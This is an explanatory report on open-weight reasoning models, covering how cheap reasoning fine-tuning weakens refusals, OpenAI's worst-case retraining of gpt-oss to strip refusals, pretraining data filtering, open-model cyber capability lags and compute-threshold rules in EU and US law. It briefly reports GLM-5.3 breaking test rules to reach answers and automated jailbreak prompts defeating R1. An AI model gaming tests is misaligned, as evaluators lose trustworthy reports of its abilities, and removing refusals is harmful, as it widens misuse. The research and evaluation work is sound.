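*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters to Alibaba's instruction-trained Qwen model of the same size. The reasoning models were LIMO, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, and s1.1, a later version of s1. Each model answered 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, and a separate moderation model judged the answers.

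| Model | Harmful answers | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-trained | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| LIMO | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 50.7% | 55.6% |
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 58.6% |

The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance cannot explain any of the increases. LIMO and s1.1 each learned from at most 1,000 worked solutions, none chosen to affect safety. Huang and colleagues note that the models with larger gains in reasoning also gave more harmful answers, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

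The comparison is less reliable for DeepSeek's model. Huang and colleagues state that all three models came from the instruction-trained Qwen model, but DeepSeek lists the base model as its starting point. If DeepSeek is right, the distilled model never had Alibaba's refusal training, and its high score reflects refusals it never learned as well as any it lost.

An answer can also count as harmful in this test without being dangerous. One question asks for a Spanish swear word, which s1.1 found after more than 700 words of reasoning. The test measures whether a model declines what it is supposed to decline, and is a poor measure of how much harm the model could help someone do.

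Refusals weakened after SFT, perhaps because every training example shows the model working through whatever the user asked. SFT also tends to disturb unrelated abilities, as described earlier. Huang and colleagues tested only models made by SFT, so their results don't show whether RLVR weakens refusals as much.

DeepSeek trained R1 for safety in its final training stage, but this protected it poorly against attempts to get past its refusals. Huang and colleagues cite Kassianik and Karbasi, who reported that automatically generated prompts succeeded against R1 every time.

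Other reasoning models refuse harmful requests well. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by Huawei researchers, compared 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were reasoning models: OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models and a version of Qwen3. The study also concludes that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. These findings are compatible because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extensive safety training that uses its reasoning, while the teams behind s1.1 and LIMO were trying to improve scores on mathematics and science.

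### What it costs to restore refusals

Huang and colleagues then tried to repair the models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 safety examples. One set paired harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The other, from a data set called SafeChain, contained long chains of thought. The table shows the results for s1.1 in percent.

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 |
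|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 |
| s1.1 | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 |
| s1.1 with short refusals | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but also erased s1.1's gains from reasoning training. Its average on the three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the original Qwen model's 40.8%. The model probably learned to stop thinking early from a thousand identical short thoughts. SafeChain lowered scores by only 7 points on average, but left the model giving harmful answers almost twice as often as the original Qwen model.

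Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's distilled model by only 1 point and cut its share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%, but LIMO lost 8 points and became no safer. A model distilled from R1 had written SafeChain's text, so Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the trained model's own writing. Either repair took about 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the main drawback is the lost accuracy.

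They call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it by comparing the model's reasoning performance J before and after the repair:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the weights of the reasoning model before safety training and θ for the weights afterwards. If Δ is negative, its size is the tax.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the tax inevitable and reports that the better repairs reduce it but still leave a slight loss. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because Huang and colleagues always added safety after the reasoning training, and a developer could instead train for both together. The SafeChain paper had also reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests.

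Later repairs try to change less of the model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that filters safety examples written by an existing reasoning model and one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance between safety and accuracy. *SAVeR$^2$* first fine-tunes the model to consider safety in its reasoning. It then selects examples of moderate difficulty, as developers do in mathematics, and applies reinforcement learning with several automatic rewards.

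A company with a product to protect has good reason to make such repairs. But someone who makes a reasoning model for $20 may not know that its refusals have changed, and someone who wants a model without refusals will not repair them.

### A developer's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

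OpenAI first produced a version that almost never refused and kept its general ability. From that version, it trained one model for biology, with web browsing and specialist questions, and another for computer security. It did not release either model.

OpenAI's threshold for concern is a rating of "High". In biology, a model reaches this rating if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, its closed reasoning model, to be below High, so Wallace and colleagues used it as the main comparison.

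In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other three tests. On one set of free-response questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the overall improvement came from the model no longer refusing and from web browsing. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. On four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than an updated R1 with browsing.

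The security training achieved less. The model practiced on 264 challenges in which it had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and find hidden text. On professional-level challenges it had not seen, its score rose by less than the margin of error. In larger simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues found two reasons for this. The original gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from weaknesses that affect any long task, such as losing track of time limits or giving up on a good approach too soon. Other methods, including SFT on solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker might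 be able to make that many attempts when searching downloaded software for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, so the small gain in cybersecurity capability reflects only what more of it adds to a finished reasoning model. An attacker who gave a base model its first reasoning training might see a much larger gain.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. Before releasing the weights, the company also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests.

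A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in this result, and OpenAI controlled nearly every part of the test. It set the threshold, trained the model, chose most of the tests and reviewed the outcome. SecureBio's tests provided some outside evidence. OpenAI published only an outline of its training, which limits the help to attackers but also prevents outsiders from checking whether a more determined effort would have made the model more capable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little training data, that they gave the model simple tools, and that additional pretraining might have helped.

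In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, which is newer than o3, as High in biology. A model about as capable as o3 may therefore have been closer to the High threshold than "below High" suggests.

The comparison with other open models, however, made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, because Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but left DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's models as they were. If an attacker could improve those models too, gpt-oss added even less to what was already available. But measuring only what each release adds can miss a large cumulative increase. If ten successive models each improve on the last by 3 points, each adds little, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as added risk.

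### Missing knowledge and unused ability

Reasoning training can bring out only abilities for which a model already has some basis. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing hazardous biology from the pretraining data would give later training less to build on. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data.

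The filter searched each document for terms from a list of biological keywords. The strictest version excluded any document with two or more listed terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. For part of the training, a milder version passed these documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

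O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, close to the 50% at which the researchers had stopped training the unfiltered model. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities were unaffected.

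The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, using 305 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtering held up more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within several hundred steps. Some of those later safeguards failed even when the further training used harmless text, much as refusals weakened in Huang and colleagues' study. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. Refusal training may be easy to undo for the same reason that reasoning takes little training to add, because both kinds of training change how a model uses abilities it already has.

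Filtering did not help when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use the passage as well as an unfiltered model could. Combining the filter with another safeguard made it harder to get answers this way, but none of the defenses held up against further training combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring for a reasoning model with a search tool, which could find and combine many passages that a novice would not understand.

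Comparing the two tests helps separate missing knowledge from unused reasoning ability. If a model fails a question but succeeds when given the relevant facts, it lacked the facts. If its score on the original question rises after brief training on unrelated reasoning problems, it probably had the facts but used them badly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a model better at deriving results from principles it has learned, but it cannot supply the results of a laboratory experiment the model has never read about. R1's gain on factual questions was small compared with its gain in mathematics, which fits this distinction.

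A milder reduction in the data may have no effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology data sets. It did not halve their use for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models performed about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that an attacker might gain little by adding biology text back. The result may also mean that half of the data was enough to teach gpt-oss most of the same facts.

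It is uncertain how far O'Brien and colleagues' result extends. Their attack used about 0.06% as much text as pretraining. The further pretraining that helped Llama with mathematics, described earlier, used 170 times as many tokens as the attack, although hazardous biology text is much scarcer than mathematics. Filtering would also be harder for computer security, because much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary programming, and removing it would make the model worse at one of its main uses.

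### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

Government institutes' most recent results on open-weight models are also about computer security. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and looked for closed models that had performed similarly.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for people with a general technical background to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. It also gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

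In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newest estimate in the table, for GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests.

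| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, general ability | – | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
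| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | – | 6 to 7 |

AISI summarizes its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network test. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

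The lag may be short partly because of when AISI measured it. The leading closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match that jump as quickly.

In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported on Moonshot's newest model shortly before the company published the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The best closed models did so on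 an average of 20 flaws.

*DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report from The Geek, describes a commercial test in which the gap looks narrower. The company Vals had models attempt multistep attacks on simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. However, a gap in scores does not convert directly into a gap in months, and easier tasks make any two models look more alike.

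Open models are also much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices. For the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 with V4-Pro. As with pass@k in mathematics, extra attempts are most useful when the attacker can check the results privately, and less useful against a company that would notice the first few failures.

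### Why a release test gives a lower bound

A test at release measures a model as its developer trained it, with the tools, prompts and number of attempts that the testers chose. People who download the weights can try many other methods, including further training, and keep whichever works best. If s(θ, m) is the score that weights θ reach with method m, and M is the set of methods people can afford, then

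best available score = max s(θ, m) over all m in M ≥ s(θ, m₀)

where m₀ is the method used in the release test. M also grows after the release as computing gets cheaper and people publish better training problems, tools and teacher models. The weights that anyone can download stay the same, but what people can do with them increases.

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly this can happen. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, both models use the same 700-billion-parameter base model, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and new synthetic training environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

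Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report. A test of GLM-5.2 in July was therefore a poor guide to what the same base model could do by August. The improvement required no new pretraining, although Z.ai's account of the cause is unconfirmed and few people who download weights have its budget or training environments.

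Assessments differ on how close GLM-5.3 came to the leading closed models. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release, puts it at the level those models had reached in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The two findings may be compatible, because GLM-5.3 could build the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview but succeed much less often.

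Evaluators allow for later improvement in several ways. One is to measure ability separately from willingness. UK AISI and CAISI turned off some of the closed models' safeguards for their joint test, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse. Another is to let a model use many tokens and record its progress as it uses more. If the score is still rising at the limit, an attacker who used more tokens would probably get further. GLM-5.2 had stalled in the simulated network, which suggests that extra tokens alone would not have helped much.

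Evaluators can also estimate the effect of more attempts, as Wallace and colleagues did with their figure of 367. But with only ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% even if all ten failed.

The most direct approach is to retrain the model before release, as OpenAI did. This raises the lower bound but still gives only a lower bound, because someone else may find better data or a better method. AISI did not try this and thinks that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do. The difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggests that the underestimate may be more than slight once further training is included.

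The score can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw the model complete some multistage attacks, but also saw it break the rules of separate tests. An answer obtained by breaking the rules is weak evidence of the skill being tested. The simulated networks also have no defenders and always contain a route to the target, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. The lower bound therefore applies only to performance on the test, and only if the model followed the rules.

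Any report of a worst-case result should therefore state the budget and date of the test. OpenAI's tests are evidence about what a skilled team with at most a few million dollars could add to gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, using the tools and training data of that time.

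## Rules and release decisions for models that others can retrain

A developer can test a finished model before releasing it, but lawmakers have to decide in advance which models need such tests. The European Union, California and New York have based that decision mainly on training compute.

### Why laws count training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", such as a serious threat to public health or security, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute is a convenient measure because it combines parameter count and amount of training data in one figure that developers can easily estimate. Developers have to reserve processors in advance, so they can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The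 Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

Training compute is a worse measure of a model's ability when a later step improves the model a lot with little compute. Suppose that pretraining takes C FLOP, the reasoning step adds a share s, and the step's compute-equivalent gain on some test is g. The legal count rises from C to (1 + s)C, while the test score rises to the level expected from pretraining with gC. V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1's reasoning training probably added about 1%, so the count hardly changes. With a gain of 10, the model would score as well on that test as one pretrained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. That factor comes from other companies' models and only from certain tests, but it shows how much the count can understate ability. The count also leaves out the compute a model uses to write longer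 answers.

Distillation widens the gap because a student model can benefit from a teacher that took a great deal of compute to train and still have a low compute count. Under the guidelines, the developer of a model that may pose systemic risk counts the compute used to generate private training examples, including those it discards. If it generates 100 solutions and keeps 10, it counts the compute for all 100. But it does not count the compute used to train the teacher or to generate publicly available examples.

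The count becomes more informative again when developers do a lot of post-training, because s is no longer small. It is least informative for training steps like R1's, and for training that starts from a model someone else has already trained to reason.

### The EU's thresholds and its exemption for open models

The EU also has a lower threshold: the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must then document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

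Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can contest the classification by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that planned safeguards make it safe enough. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in this category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which is the main way these rules could apply to a model like R1.

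Open models get a partial exemption. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It cannot ban commercial use or require large companies to buy a separate licence, but it can include proportionate safety restrictions. A provider that qualifies does not have to write the technical documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs the copyright policy and the data summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

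The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model, so the compute adds up. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which reportedly share a base, would count as one model. If a provider used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, released the model, and months later added 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model would cross the threshold at that point.

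These duties began on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market, including R1, have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On August 29, the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 companies had to explain missing summaries of their training data, and other requests concerned safety and outside testing. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission's power to fine model providers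 took effect on schedule.

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. Raising the threshold would keep the category small, but it would also exempt more models that cheap post-training could make highly capable. The Commission would therefore need to make more frequent use of its power to designate models by capability.

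### The one-third rule

Someone other than the provider may retrain a model. The Commission's guidelines say that this person or company normally becomes a provider only if

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process on a larger model. When it published the threshold in its guidelines in July 2025, it acknowledged that few modifications would meet it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

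A company that downloaded V3's base model and repeated R1's reinforcement learning would not become a provider, because it would stay below the threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original 3 × 10^24. Epoch AI's early estimate for R1-Zero, now known to be far too high, was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the original compute. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. If this excludes generating the rollouts, which made up half of Epoch AI's estimate, the share falls to 10%. The figures DeepSeek later published put the share below 1%.

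Cursor's Composer 2 is above the threshold. Cursor used about three times as much compute on its own training as had gone into the base model, Kimi K2.5. That is about nine times the threshold, and it would still be well over if half of that compute went into writing rollouts and was not counted. As a provider, Cursor would have to document its changes and summarize the data it added, but not redo Moonshot's documentation.

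Cursor might have larger obligations too. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the guidelines count the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from. By the rough estimate given earlier, Moonshot used 3 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor 9 × 10^24. Neither company's share would reach the threshold alone, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 would be slightly above it. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in such estimates, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold.

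The rule also has a gap just below 10^25. If a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, another company could add 2 × 10^24 and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The addition is less than a third of the base model's compute, so that company is not a provider, and the original provider's training never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still act, because the one-third rule is only an indication and the Commission can designate models itself.

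When a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead. For a model without systemic risk, this limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Whether R1-Zero's training exceeds it depends on the estimate used. Epoch AI's figure is 18 times the limit, while the corrected calculations give 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below it.

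A much smaller step can matter more to users than to the law. Using the Commission's formula for processor time and its assumption of 50% efficiency, the s1 training run took

16 processors × 1,560 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The starting model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train, so the one-third threshold was nearly 100,000 times the compute used in the run that almost doubled the model's AIME score. The Commission had good reason to spare people who make such small changes, since a student who spends $20 on a mathematics model cannot be expected to carry out a safety assessment.

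The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification of that size would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which include nearly all the cheap reasoning training described earlier. But only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess that risk. For a base model like V3, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, these rules don't require any testing of what the resulting reasoning model can do, either by the company that publishes the weights or by the one that adds the reasoning training.

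### California, New York and China

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count includes initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. The statute lists reinforcement learning among these, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to post-training.

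A person is a "frontier developer" under the statute only if they have also used, or intend to use, that much computing, so fine-tuning someone else's frontier model for a few dollars does not bring them under the law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That original version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It would have applied to large distillation projects that the EU's count can miss, but a run like s1 would have cost far too little to qualify.

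New York has since amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the new definition of a frontier model, which, like California's, starts at 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that revenue now determines which developers count as large. It is less clear whether the amended act still has a separate rule for distilled models. The National Law Review described one before the amendment became law, but California's similar definition has none. Without such a rule, a developer could distill a frontier model into a student that took a hundredth as much compute and stay outside both laws.

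| Law | Compute threshold | Treatment of later training | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 for general-purpose models, 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | The provider's own training adds to the total; another company normally becomes a provider above one third of the original compute | In force, with fines since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications add to the total | In force since January 1, 2026 |
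| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Follows California's approach; a separate rule for distillation is uncertain | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Neither state's law would apply to the two EU cases, because R1's total is at most 3.6% of the threshold by Epoch AI's high estimate, and Composer 2's is about 12%. Both laws also face a federal challenge. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and that his policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

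Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Language models considered "world-leading" could also face restrictions abroad. A rule based on what a model can do could cover a model that became dangerous through a training step that used little compute, which a compute threshold might miss. But officials would have to decide whether the rule applies to a base model that cannot carry out such attacks when released but could be trained to later.

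### The case for publishing weights

Much of the evidence on reasoning training exists because companies published their models' weights. Researchers could compare base models with trained ones over hundreds of attempts, adjust their activations, and detect when they reproduced test problems from memory. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow such work. Without such work, the public would depend on developers' own accounts of what their training does.

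Open weights also let companies compete without paying for pretraining, as Cursor did. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists other reasons organizations adopt them, including lower costs, control over their data and less dependence on a few foreign suppliers. Canada's 2026 AI strategy supports open models partly to reduce that dependence.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organizations for defensive security work, so a hospital or small company outside that group needs another way to find weaknesses in its software. With an open-weight model, it can search for them privately and adapt the model to its systems.

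Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open weights should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, after allowing for existing defenses. They found that research at the time was too thin to establish this for most kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same standard in its 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government not to restrict them at that point, but to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

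This standard is better than asking whether a model could help a criminal, since a search engine would fail that test too. However, evaluators need to apply it to retrained models. In the notation used earlier for release tests, the added ability is

max s(new, m) − max s(old, m), over all affordable methods m

Suppose an older open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skills, and people can raise this to 60 with further training. A new base model scores 45 but can reach 80. The new model adds 5 points of ability if we compare the models as released, but 20 if we compare them after further training. Comparing models as released can also overstate the added ability. If the new model is already well trained, it might score 65 at release and reach perhaps 68 with further training. It would then appear to add 25 points at release, but only about 8 after both models are trained further.

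### The case for restraint

Waiting to publish a model's weights keeps both options open, because publication is irreversible. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, recognizes that open weights benefit research and people with few resources. It also warns that developers cannot recall them, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to detect because the models run outside the developer's control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks that export controls can work only at certain points, since developers lose control once they publish.

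Cheap post-training makes this argument much stronger, because people will retrain the weights with methods that did not exist when the developer tested the model. A developer that relies on release tests is therefore more likely to underestimate the eventual risk than overestimate it.

Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers find open models useful, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without one, which the marginal-risk standard requires.

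The best argument against restraint is that waiting achieves little if someone else publishes an equally capable model. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months, and several companies are competing to release the best open model. A developer whose model is no better than existing open ones, even after retraining, would prevent little harm by withholding it. The developer of the most capable open model has a harder decision, because its release determines how capable a model everyone can build on.

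Few of the leading companies seem to want a blanket ban on open-weight models. Anthropic, which restricts its most capable systems, joined Nvidia in opposing one in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A ban in one country would also have little effect on weights already on computers elsewhere. The more practical question is what a developer can do before publishing the weights.

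### Options between open and closed

The simplest option is to delay release. In the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organizations about flaws in their systems. Such a delay helps if those organizations fix the flaws before attackers get the model, but many take longer than two weeks to install updates. Delay helps less with biological risks, because a warning cannot remove the weakness an attacker would exploit. Delay also doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't reduce the risk from later retraining. The developer loses some time in a fast-moving market, and users wait longer for the benefits.

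Filtering the pretraining data makes a more lasting change and takes little computing, as O'Brien and colleagues' experiments showed. But the developer must choose it before pretraining, and it cannot repair a base model that is already public. It suits hazardous biology better than computer security, and it makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers in the filtered subject.

Chinese developers have recently tried to reduce their models' offensive cyber skills without closing the models completely. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reduction may last if the companies removed the underlying knowledge, but if they only trained the models to refuse or perform badly, others can probably reverse it with a small training step, much as OpenAI removed the refusals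 from gpt-oss in its own tests.

Worst-case testing gives the developer better information for the release decision, though it leaves the model unchanged. It requires a skilled team, suitable problems and enough computing to imitate a serious attacker. The limit in the one-third rule may be a sensible minimum budget, because a modifier can spend up to that amount without taking on a provider's duties. For V3, a third of the pretraining cost is about $1.8 million, close to the resources of the attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss. A company that can pretrain such a model can afford this, but most university groups that publish small models cannot. Those groups could share tests, or rely on results for a stronger model that is already public.

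A developer can also publish the finished reasoning model and keep the base model private, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Its release tests then cover a model closer to the one people will use, and later training may produce fewer surprises because the developer has already made some of the easy gains.

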